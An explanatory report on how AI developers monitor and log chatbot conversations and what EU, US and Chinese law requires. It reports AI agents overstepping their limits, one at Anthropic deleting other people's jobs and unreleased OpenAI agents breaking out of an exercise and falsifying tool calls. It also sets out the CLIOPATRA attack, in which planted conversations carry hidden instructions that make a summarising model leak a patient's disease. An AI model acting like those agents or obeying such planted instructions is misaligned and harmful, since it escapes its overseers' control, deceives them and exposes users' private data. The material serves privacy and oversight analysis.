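The best-documented system for aggregate analysis is Anthropic Insights, which Anthropic called Clio until August 2026. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how the system works. Suppose the patient with the lump in her neck asks Claude about it from her own account, and her conversation is sampled.

Claude first reads the conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what the user wants and which language she writes in. Each answer is called a facet. Claude has instructions to leave out names and other private details, so it might summarize her request as "asks whether a neck lump needs urgent attention".

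Software then converts that sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means uses these numbers to sort the conversations into groups. It places a set of centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The patient's conversation would probably end up in a group with others about lumps and swellings.

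Next, the system discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. It needs both thresholds because one person can hold fifty conversations about the same illness. For each remaining group, Claude reads a sample of its summaries, and some from other groups for contrast, then writes a title and a short description. Finally, Claude scores each description from 1 to 5 for privacy, and the system removes those that fail. A score of 3, which passes, means the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. An analyst would then see a title such as "Get advice about unexplained lumps" and the size of the group.

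This method can reveal things that can't be seen in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no individual conversation broke its rules. Anthropic also found mistakes in its classifiers, which had wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed sexual content when a user asked for a translation.

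However, Anthropic removes some of the privacy protections when it looks for misuse. It drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. The promise that analysts see only anonymous patterns therefore applies only to the research version. Even there, users have to trust that Claude follows its instructions and that the few staff with access to raw conversations respect the rules.

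### How accurate are the patterns?

Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 artificial conversations about 20 known subjects, in 15 languages. It assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, which matter most for safety, accuracy fell to 84%. They suspect this was partly because Claude's tendency to avoid writing harmful material made the test conversations worse.

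They also checked 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where Claude left out some of the requests. It tended to keep the more harmful ones, which helps with finding misuse but makes ordinary use look worse than it is.

The descriptions have a similar bias. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the instructions for writing them slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Claude may therefore describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories, rather than these groups, to measure how common a harm is.

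### Three outside studies

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies, and none of them saw any conversations. According to the appendix, the "roughly 250,000" conversations mentioned in Anthropic's announcement is the number for each group, not the total. All the conversations came from consumer accounts in April and May 2026.

| Group | Sample | Findings | Groups of conversations Anthropic redacted or removed |
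|---|---|---|---|
| Social and Language Technologies Lab, Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | Over half involved delegating consequential work; people set the direction in nearly three-quarters | 1.9%, covering 4.28% of conversations |
| Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | Preliminary: users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed | 3.33%, covering 3.85% of conversations, plus all results for one question |
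| METR | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | Preliminary: newer models save users more time | 1.8%, covering 2.96% of conversations |

The Stanford result is the most surprising, because earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep consequential tasks for themselves. But it depends on Claude's judgment of which tasks were consequential, which the researchers could not check by reading the conversations. METR partly solved this problem by checking Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI against known times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated. The Oxford study was about feelings, and Anthropic warns that its published accuracy figures do not cover questions about users' emotions or Claude's behaviour.

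The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, so some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories in the real study. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that poor wording had distorted them.

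Under the contract, Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers could otherwise publish any findings, including ones that embarrassed the company. Anthropic says it redacted descriptions of misuse only where they explained how users had got around its safeguards, and it gave the researchers a reason for each change.

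This independence is real but limited, because Anthropic still controlled who could ask questions and what data they received. It chose groups it already knew, paid for the analysis, checked the proposals for legal risk and made the final decision on what to share. Researchers it did not invite had no right to take part. Anthropic has since invited others to express interest and published the data that the three groups received.

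### Can an outsider recover private details?

Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information remained at each stage for a sample of 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group. This share fell to about 1.5% after Claude summarised them, and the researchers found no such details in the final descriptions.

However, Claude did the scoring, so the result depends on whether it can recognise private information. In a separate check, it classified 98% of 1,237 examples correctly. The researchers had created the private examples by inserting fictional details, such as names and addresses, into descriptions. The check shows that Claude can detect obvious identifiers, but people can also recognise someone from a combination of ordinary facts.

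For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave the descriptions to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group.

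Descriptions that quote users are much easier to exploit. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and similar details in 3,000 artificial conversations, then had software describe each group of conversations by quoting examples. Of the 52 groups with planted details, 50 leaked at least one. Withholding groups of fewer than 25 conversations and masking identifiers stopped every leak, but reduced the published groups from 54 to 32. The test favoured the defence because the masking software was set up to recognise the planted details.

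Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) present the most serious challenge to Anthropic's design in *CLIOPATRA*. They attacked a local copy of the system, using 100 invented patients hidden among 1,000 public conversations. The attacker knows a patient's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. The attacker adds conversations that resemble the patient's, so that the software groups them together. The added conversations contain hidden instructions that make the summarising model reveal what the patient wrote.

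The headline result, that the attack works in up to 65% of cases, comes from a version of the system built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models. In the version built on Claude, the attack produced no answer for 83 of the 100 patients but was correct for the other 17. Guessing from the same known details, without the system's output, was right less than a quarter of the time. With 100,000 conversations in the sample, the attack on the Claude version recovered the disease for only 2% of patients, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms.

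Across four families of models, the automated privacy check rejected none of the 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease, and gave more than half of them the top score. It treated age, sex and illness as general information, which they are to a stranger, but a colleague who knows that the patient is 43 and has a lump in her neck could learn a lot from them.

Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in random sampling and get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that some malicious groups already send Claude enormous numbers of messages. They also argue that the Imperial audit did not consider such an attacker.

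Sampling protects users better than this reply suggests. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 1,000, the attacker would need to plant about 1,000 conversations for each one that entered the sample, and the patient's own conversation would still have only a one in 1,000 chance of being included. The attack is therefore a poor way to expose a specific person through a study like the 2026 pilot. It would be more dangerous if a company analysed all its traffic, or all the traffic of one small service. The attack also shows that several imperfect filters can fail together, because the same hidden instruction can pass through each of them.

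### A mathematical limit on what the results reveal

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model recognising private information. It limits how much any one record can change the published result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E,

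Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller value gives more privacy. The term δ (delta) allows for a very small chance that the limit fails. In the example below, δ is zero.

Suppose a developer publishes the number of people who asked about neck lumps this week, counting each person once. Adding or removing the patient changes the true count by at most 1. To hide that difference, the developer adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, in which the likelihood of an error z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b). The scale b sets the typical size of the errors. Changing the true count by 1 changes the likelihood of any published number by a factor of at most e^(1/b). For ε = 0.5, this factor must not exceed e^0.5, so b has to be at least 2.

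| True count | Range that contains the published number 95% of the time | Largest error in that range, as a share of the true count |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,994 to 3,006 | 0.2% |
| 3 | −3 to 9 | 200% |

The noise makes no practical difference to a count of 3,000, but it makes a count of 3 almost meaningless. A true count of 3 has about an 11% chance of appearing as zero or less, and a true count of zero is equally likely to appear as 3 or more.

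The factor e^0.5, about 1.65, limits what the patient's employer can learn about her. If he thought there was a 10% chance that she had asked about a lump, the published number could raise his estimate to at most about 15.5%, even if he knew what everyone else in the data had asked.

If the developer counted conversations instead of people and the patient had 40 conversations about her lump, removing her would change the count by 40. Keeping ε at 0.5 for her would require noise of scale 80, which could move a count of 3,000 by 200. If the developer kept the noise at scale 2, each conversation would have the promised protection, but the patient's total ε would be 20, and e^20 is about 485 million. Counting each person only once avoids the problem, although the result then doesn't show how often people come back. Publishing counts repeatedly also weakens the protection, because the ε values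 add up. If the patient asked about her lump every week for a year and appeared in 52 weekly counts, her total ε would be 26.

Differential privacy is harder to apply to written descriptions than to counts. Urania, a system from Google Research, groups conversations with a differentially private version of k-means and adds noise to the size of each group. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a prepared list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the description receives only the most common keywords, so a hidden instruction in a conversation never reaches it. The descriptions lose detail as a result, since a list of about 200 keywords may have no word for a new kind of scam.

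Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With ε = 25 and Claude models, only 48% of the diseases the attack reported were correct, compared with 100% against Clio. This improvement is encouraging, but the formal guarantee explains little of it, because an ε of 25 allows one conversation to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 72 billion. The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person, so the patient with 40 conversations has much weaker protection than the stated ε suggests.

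Even a small ε protects people only from those who see the published results. The developer still holds the original conversations, and users have to trust it to add the right noise and keep an honest record of what it has already published. Someone who sees 3,004 cannot tell whether the developer added any noise.

### Computing that the operator cannot see

Confidential computing aims to hide conversations from the company that runs the computers. The processor encrypts a program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who inspects the machine sees only scrambled data. Before a user's phone sends a message, it requests an attestation from the chip, a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the running software. The phone sends the message only if the fingerprint matches a version that outsiders could inspect. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024,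 works similarly, and Apple publishes the server software for researchers to examine.

A developer could run a system like Anthropic Insights in this way and release only the final descriptions and counts. No employee could then look up the patient's message out of curiosity. If a government ordered the developer to install software that copied messages, installing it would change the fingerprint, and phones that checked the fingerprint would stop sending data.

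But the program inside still reads everything, and attestation shows only which program it is. A program that forwards every flagged conversation to staff would pass the check if it was the published version. Users therefore have to trust the people who inspected the code, as well as the chip's manufacturer, whose signature makes the attestation credible. Researchers have extracted secrets from such chips, in some cases by attaching equipment to the machine. Physical access is a particular weakness here because the system is supposed to protect users from the operator, which usually has the machine in its own building.

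### Logs that need several keys

A sealed log stores every conversation encrypted, with the key split among several parties. Suppose the developer, a regulator and an independent privacy body each hold a share, and any two of them can open a record. In a toy version, the key is 7, which is where the line y = 7 + 4x crosses the vertical axis, and each party receives one point on the line.

| Party | Share |
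|---|---|
| Developer | x = 1, y = 11 |
| Regulator | x = 2, y = 15 |
| Privacy body | x = 3, y = 19 |

Each party holds one point on a line, called a share, and the key is where the line crosses the axis. Any two parties can combine their points to draw the line and find the key. One party can't find it alone, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key.

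If the patient complained that the clinic's assistant had given her a routine slot, the regulator and the privacy body could open her record even if the developer objected. Each conversation should have its own key, since a single key for the whole log would also expose every other patient's conversations. This arrangement answers much of the republican objection to stored conversations, because no party can read them at its own discretion. It also makes long retention less dangerous, which would help with harms that take months to appear.

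The model has to read a message to answer it, so the log can only be sealed afterwards. Patients must trust the developer not to keep an unsealed copy, and trust the key holders not to collude. The holders must also keep their shares safe, because losing two of the three would make the log permanently unreadable. If the software writes a false entry, a sealed log preserves it, just as a tamper-evident log does. Nobody can search a sealed log for patterns, so any filtering or aggregate analysis has to happen before sealing or inside a confidential computer.

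### The person hidden in the crowd

Monitoring methods that hide individual users also hide the dangerous ones. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot find rare patterns, such as a single example of extreme misuse. A system like Clio might have grouped the Tumbler Ridge shooter's descriptions of gun violence with crime fiction, under a title that raised no concern.

With differential privacy, this limit follows from the definition. Suppose a developer built an alarm that used only results published with ε = 0.5, and accepted a false alarm in one week out of 1,000. If one user who was planning a shooting had a single conversation that week, the chance of an alarm could rise to at most 1.65 in 1,000. Better software could not raise that maximum, because an alarm that reliably detected him would also reveal whether the patient had asked about her lump. Anthropic removes the group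 thresholds when it looks for misuse, which is a practical response to the same problem.

Aggregate analysis can hide people who have been wronged in the same way. If the clinic's assistant gives one patient the wrong appointment, her conversation is grouped with thousands of others under "book a medical appointment". Aggregate analysis would work much better if assistants at many clinics made the same mistake. If 400 of 3,000 patients with urgent symptoms were given routine slots, noise of scale 2 would hardly affect the figure, and the pattern might be clear before any patient knew enough to complain. But the analysis would have to include the clinics' data, and Anthropic excluded business customers from both the results in the original Clio paper and the 2026 pilot.

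The letting agency that turns away applicants with foreign-sounding names falls between these cases. It may receive only a dozen such applications a year, too few to count reliably once noise is added. An analysis of hundreds of agencies could show that discrimination was common without showing which agencies discriminated.

Individual complaints can fill part of this gap. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose that people affected by an AI system report bad experiences to a body that looks for patterns and acts on them. They describe how users complained online in April 2025 that an update to ChatGPT had made it validate conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. That fault was easy to notice and share, but an error that affects only a few people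 may never attract attention on social media.

One advantage of a reporting system over Anthropic Insights is that investigators can follow up individual cases, because the people who complain have chosen to reveal them. Dai and colleagues give the example of a charity that collects reports from a bank's loan applicants and looks for a group with an unusually high rate of complaints. The letting agency's applicants could do something similar, but only if they suspected discrimination. A reporting system also can't rely on dangerous users to report themselves.

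### Is automated reading an intrusion?

All these techniques except the sealed log depend on software reading what people wrote. The patient shared her symptom to get an answer, and the chatbot had to read it to give her one. Reading it again to classify her or study her mood serves somebody else's purpose. Similarly, a doctor's secretary who types a letter about her lump isn't entitled to use it for a survey.

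Automated reading is also far cheaper than human reading. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost $48.81. At that price, a company could analyse 100 million conversations for about $49,000. At one minute per conversation, more than 200,000 people would need a full working day to read that many. Most conversations used to be private partly because reading them all cost too much, which is no longer true.

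The strength of the objection depends mainly on what the software produces. Suppose a program reads the patient's message, adds one to a noisy count and keeps nothing else. Nobody can learn much about her from the result or use it against her, so the intrusion is slight. If the program instead writes "anxious about her health" beside her account name, it creates a claim about her that she did not make and cannot correct, and that could later affect how the company treats her. This seems a real intrusion even if no employee ever opens the file. Safety scores attached to accounts are more like this label than the noisy count, so they need a stronger justification, such as preventing serious harm, and should be deleted soon if they turn out to be wrong.

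A published count can harm a group even if it protects each individual's privacy. If a company reported that speakers of a certain language often asked how to avoid immigration officers, authorities might become more suspicious of all speakers of that language, including those who had never used a chatbot. Tamkin and colleagues recognise this risk. Differential privacy does not prevent it, because it is designed to keep large patterns visible.

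Users also can't see which kind of program is reading their messages. Anthropic acknowledges in *Clio* (2024), the post introducing the system, that some people may find it invasive despite its protections. Such a person might avoid asking a sensitive question whether the software only counts questions like it or keeps a file on her. Clear descriptions of the system help, and attestation could let experts check them, but neither lets her choose whether it reads her messages.

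Companies could let people opt out of having their conversations analyzed for research. Anthropic took the Claude Code sample only from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models, but it mentions no such condition for the Claude.ai samples. Opt-outs would make the results somewhat less representative, since people who refuse probably ask more sensitive questions, but this is a modest drawback for studies of how people work or feel. An opt-out would not work for abuse detection, because people planning abuse would be among the first to use it.

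## What does the law require to be logged and reported?

A company that voluntarily keeps logs, or lets users opt out of having their chats analysed, can later decide to stop. Legislators have begun to make some of these decisions for companies. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages.

Most of the Act's logging duties cover only "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. Annex I lists regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, in which AI may perform a safety function. An ordinary chatbot is on neither list. The clinic's booking assistant would probably fall outside these duties too, unless its maker intended it to sort emergency patients or sold it as a medical device. The letting agency's agent would probably also fall outside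 them, because Annex III doesn't list private renting, even though a rejected tenant suffers much the same harm as a rejected job applicant.

### Which duties apply now?

Companies were due to follow most of the high-risk rules from August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the start to December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for Annex I products, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

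| Duty | Article | Formal start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build high-risk systems that can record events | 12 | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Postponed |
| Keep those logs for at least six months | 19 and 26(6) | Same dates | Postponed |
| Monitor high-risk systems after sale | 72 | 2 August 2026 | No practical effect yet |
| Report serious incidents with high-risk systems | 73 | 2 August 2026 | No practical effect yet |
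| Document and report serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | 55 | 2 August 2025 | Applies; models already on sale by that date have until 2 August 2027 |

Published guides disagree about when Article 73 starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2026, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives December 2027 for Annex III systems. Both dates are defensible, because Article 73 is outside the postponed chapter but covers only high-risk systems, which are defined inside that chapter. In the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides on the original proposal, officials explained that duties in this position may formally apply but have no practical effect, because nobody is subject to them yet. They were discussing the article on the right to an explanation, but their reasoning seems to apply equally to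 Articles 72 and 73. A vendor that discovered this month that its hiring software unfairly rejected women would therefore probably have no duty under the Act to report it.

Some systems may never have to comply. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch in November 2027 instead of January 2028. Hiring software changes often, so any one product may not stay exempt for long. But the developer of the underlying model might update that model under the same name, as DeepSeek did, and the vendor may not know that anything has changed.

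### One hiring system, from CV to shortlist

Suppose a supermarket chain advertises for a warehouse manager in January 2028 and receives 400 applications. It screens them with software that a small vendor built on a large developer's model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into five stages. The software extracts facts from each CV, converts them into numbers, scores the applicant against the job description and ranks everyone by score. A recruiter then decides.

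One applicant has run warehouses for nine years. She listed her experience in a table, but the software misread it as nine months, and she ranks 212th. To find the mistake, an investigator would need something like the following records.

| Stage | Useful record | Who probably controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts | Her CV and the text the software took from it | Vendor |
| Converting to numbers | Version of the model that did the conversion | Vendor |
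| Scoring | Instructions to the model, its answer and her score | Vendor; the model's developer may hold a copy |
| Ranking | Her place and the cut-off for the shortlist | Vendor and chain |
| Decision | Which recruiter decided, and whether he opened her CV | Chain |

Article 12 doesn't list any of these records. It requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for" automatic logs throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, help the vendor monitor the product after sale, and help the customer monitor its operation. The Act gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Those logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match and the people who checked it. The Act doesn't expressly require a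 hiring log to name the recruiter who accepted the ranking.

Engineers have tried to fill in the detail. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* interprets Article 12 as calling for a log of each answer the model gives and identifiers for the data and training run behind the model. A vendor that followed this advice carefully would probably keep the extracted text, and the "nine months" would be easy to find. A less careful vendor might log only the time, an applicant number and a score of 31 out of 100, and argue that this was enough. An investigator would know that the applicant scored badly but not why.

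The vendor might also try to avoid the high-risk rules. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, provided they don't profile people. A company that sold only the tool for extracting text from CVs, which made the mistake in this example, might claim this exemption, though it would have to document its reasons.

Under the Act, the vendor is the "provider" of the hiring system and the chain is its deployer. Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the vendor to keep logs "under their control" for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. According to Taylor Wessing's summary, Article 26(6) gives the chain the same duty for logs under its own control. Who holds most of the log depends on whether the software runs on the vendor's servers or the chain's own machines.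 The vendor must also explain to its customers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, according to datenschutz notizen. Neither retention article specifies who must keep the old logs if the chain cancels its subscription after three months.

The developer of the underlying model has no duty under Article 19 because it doesn't provide the hiring system. It might delete the vendor's prompts after 30 days, or immediately under a zero-retention contract. The vendor therefore has to save the model's answers as they arrive. Punzi and colleagues point out that vendors also depend on the model's developer for technical information they need to show that they comply.

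Whether the six-month minimum is long enough for the applicant depends on the country. In Germany, a rejected candidate who suspects discrimination generally has two months to complain to the employer in writing and three more to sue, so six months is just enough. In France, she has five years from the day the discrimination comes to light. The Act also requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, which could justify keeping logs for longer in France, but a chain that deletes them after six months could also claim to have complied.

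### Monitoring after sale and serious incidents

Article 72 requires the vendor to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing information about how its product performs throughout its lifetime. A vendor with 200 customers could notice that CVs containing tables get low scores everywhere, while a chain with one vacancy almost certainly could not. The plan's contents matter because a vendor could monitor crashes and response times without ever checking whether the software reads CVs correctly. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template, which leaves vendors of hiring software three months before the rules apply to them.

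If monitoring reveals a serious incident, Article 73 requires the vendor to report it. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A misread table might only be a defect, but if the software marked down women for gaps caused by maternity leave, it could breach EU equality law, and the vendor would have to report it.

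The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the vendor to report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after it or its customer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people in several member states. Discrimination by the same software in five countries might therefore fall under the two-day limit, while discrimination by one employer would not. The vendor reports to the authority of the country where the incident happened, or to the Commission's AI Office if it also developed the underlying model.

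The vendor can send an incomplete report and finish it later. While it investigates, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This sensibly protects evidence, but Article 73 doesn't expressly require the vendor to stop deleting logs on its usual schedule.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these reports by August 2025 and published a draft that September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Under the draft, a customer that can't reach the vendor within 24 hours takes over the duty to report, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). None of these deadlines helps if nobody notices the incident. The 15 days never begin if the rejected applicant doesn't know about the error and the chain sees a plausible shortlist.

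### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, as the models behind the best-known chatbots did. Developers of systemic-risk models must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible remedies (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading Western developers have signed, suggests limits of two to fifteen days depending on the harm. Under the code, developers should also keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years.

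This duty requires developers to keep a file on each serious incident, but not to log everyday use. A developer that kept no conversations could still comply by carefully documenting the incidents that users and journalists brought to its attention, though it would have fewer incidents to document.

### Keeping logs under the GDPR

The log of 400 applications also contains personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what the chain may keep. Under the principle of data minimisation, the chain may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Under storage limitation, it may not keep that data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. People can also ask it to erase their data in certain circumstances, for example once the data is no longer needed.

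The AI Act does not override these rules, because Article 2 leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from a few stated exceptions, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 19 also allows data-protection law to change the six-month minimum. The GDPR in turn lets organisations process data to meet a legal obligation, and lets them refuse to erase data that such an obligation requires them to keep. Each law therefore defers to the other, but in practice they fit together reasonably well once the logging duty exists. If the applicant asks the chain to delete everything after two months, it can keep the log entries that the Act requires, but it should remove her from its mailing list for future vacancies.

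The vagueness of Article 12 weakens this defence. A face-recognition company can point to a list of what it must record, but a chain that copied every applicant's photograph and home address into its log would struggle to show that the Act required it. The defence is also unavailable before December 2027, when the postponed duty becomes a legal obligation. An employer that keeps hiring logs today needs another justification, such as a legitimate interest in checking its software or defending itself against legal claims.

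The chain can satisfy both laws by deciding what each record is for before it collects any. The best place to start is the model's input. If the software removes names, photographs and addresses before scoring, those details can't directly affect the score, so the chain doesn't need to log them. The log can identify each applicant by number, and the chain can keep the list that links numbers to names in a separate file that few people can open. The log is still personal data, because the chain can match the numbers to names, but a stolen copy would do less harm.

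The chain then needs a deletion date and a way to pause deletion. It might keep the extracted text, scores and decisions for six months, or longer where applicants have longer to sue, and keep the records of anyone who complains past that date. After that, it could keep only statistics, such as the share of applicants with career breaks who reached the shortlist. It would be harder to justify keeping all 400 CVs for five years because one applicant might sue in France than to justify keeping the scores and the reasons for them.

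Deleting data can conflict with keeping a tamper-evident log. If the chain erased a CV from the middle of the log, nobody could recalculate the fingerprints that depend on it. The chain can instead store the CV elsewhere and log only a fingerprint calculated from the CV and a long random number. When the CV has to be deleted, the chain deletes the random number too. The log still passes its checks, and without the random number nobody can test whether a guessed CV matches the remaining fingerprint.

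Testing for discrimination may require data the chain would otherwise avoid. The chain can't easily tell whether the software disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it, and the GDPR normally prohibits using such data. The 2026 amendments allow vendors and deployers to use it to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, if not before.

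The GDPR can also make logs more useful, because it gives people a right to see the personal data that an organisation holds about them and to have errors corrected. If the applicant asked for hers, she could spot the "nine months" herself, but only if the chain had kept the extracted text rather than deleting it to protect her privacy.

### Rules in the United States and China

American legislation has focused on developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. It places extra duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter reporting deadline. China's rules are older and broader, and some apply to almost any company that runs an online service.

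| Law | Who is covered | Incidents or records | Deadline or period | Recipient | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, in urgent cases | 1 January 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
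| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | The state, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | Network operators, including online AI services | Network logs | Keep for at least six months | None; the company keeps them | June 2017 |
| China, interim measures on generative AI | Services offered to the public in China | Illegal content and illegal use | Keep records and report; no number of days | The competent authorities | August 2023 |

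Summaries of SB 53 differ on who must report incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, limits the duty to large developers, but the California Legislature's digest of the bill and Brookings both use the wider term "frontier developer". The legislature's wording is the better guide. The difference affects whether a young company that has trained a very powerful model but earns little from it must report incidents.

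California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control of a model, but only if they cause death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition requires no injury when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

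China comes closest to a general duty to log chatbots, but a network log need not include the conversation and may show only when an account connected and disconnected. The measures on generative AI also prohibit providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping inputs that could identify a user. So a Chinese chatbot company must keep some records of every session and fuller records when it finds something illegal, but the rules leave considerable room for interpretation between those two requirements.

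### Chatbots and developers' own agents

Of these laws, only China's imposes a general duty to keep logs of ordinary chatbot use, and none specifically requires a developer to log what its own AI agents do inside the company. The EU requires logs of high-risk uses, while the American laws mostly require reports after something has gone wrong. Rules for particular industries add some requirements. For example, the AI Act requires banks to keep their high-risk systems' logs with the other records required by financial law. Such rules usually won't cover a developer's internal coding agent.

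California's law covers internal use by requiring companies to send the state risk assessments every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. But a summary of an assessment is the company's opinion of its risks, and the law doesn't require the company to keep the logs someone would need to check that opinion. When an unmonitored agent at Anthropic deleted other people's jobs, there was no transcript. This was a failure of the company's own practice, and these laws would not have required a transcript.

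Since the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office can also order a company to keep the data and documents needed to check compliance. This power covers products such as ChatGPT and Claude, where one company develops both the model and the system. An order can't recover anything the company has already deleted.

The Act may not cover internal tests, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It does cover "testing in real world conditions", but it defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose, which hardly fits agents that break out of an exercise. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model, so OpenAI would have a strong argument that the exclusion applied to them.

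The attack might not have qualified as a critical safety incident under California law either. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from it, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The agents' falsified tool calls might count as deceiving the developer, but only if they also showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether they did.

The lack of a duty to keep logs is easier to defend for chatbots than for internal agents. A law that made companies keep every conversation for six months would override the 72-hour and 30-day limits on how long they keep temporary chats, and would expose the conversations of millions of people in order to catch a few. A developer's internal agents have no privacy to protect. Their logs may contain trade secrets and some personal details about staff, but a company can restrict access to the logs without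 deleting them.

Reporting deadlines make such logs more important. Suppose the Hugging Face attack had been reportable everywhere and the reporting periods had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August, but METR's visit to OpenAI did not begin until 15 August. The authorities would have had OpenAI's first account well before any outsider could check it, and any later check would have depended on transcripts that OpenAI had chosen to keep.

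## What should regulators be able to see?

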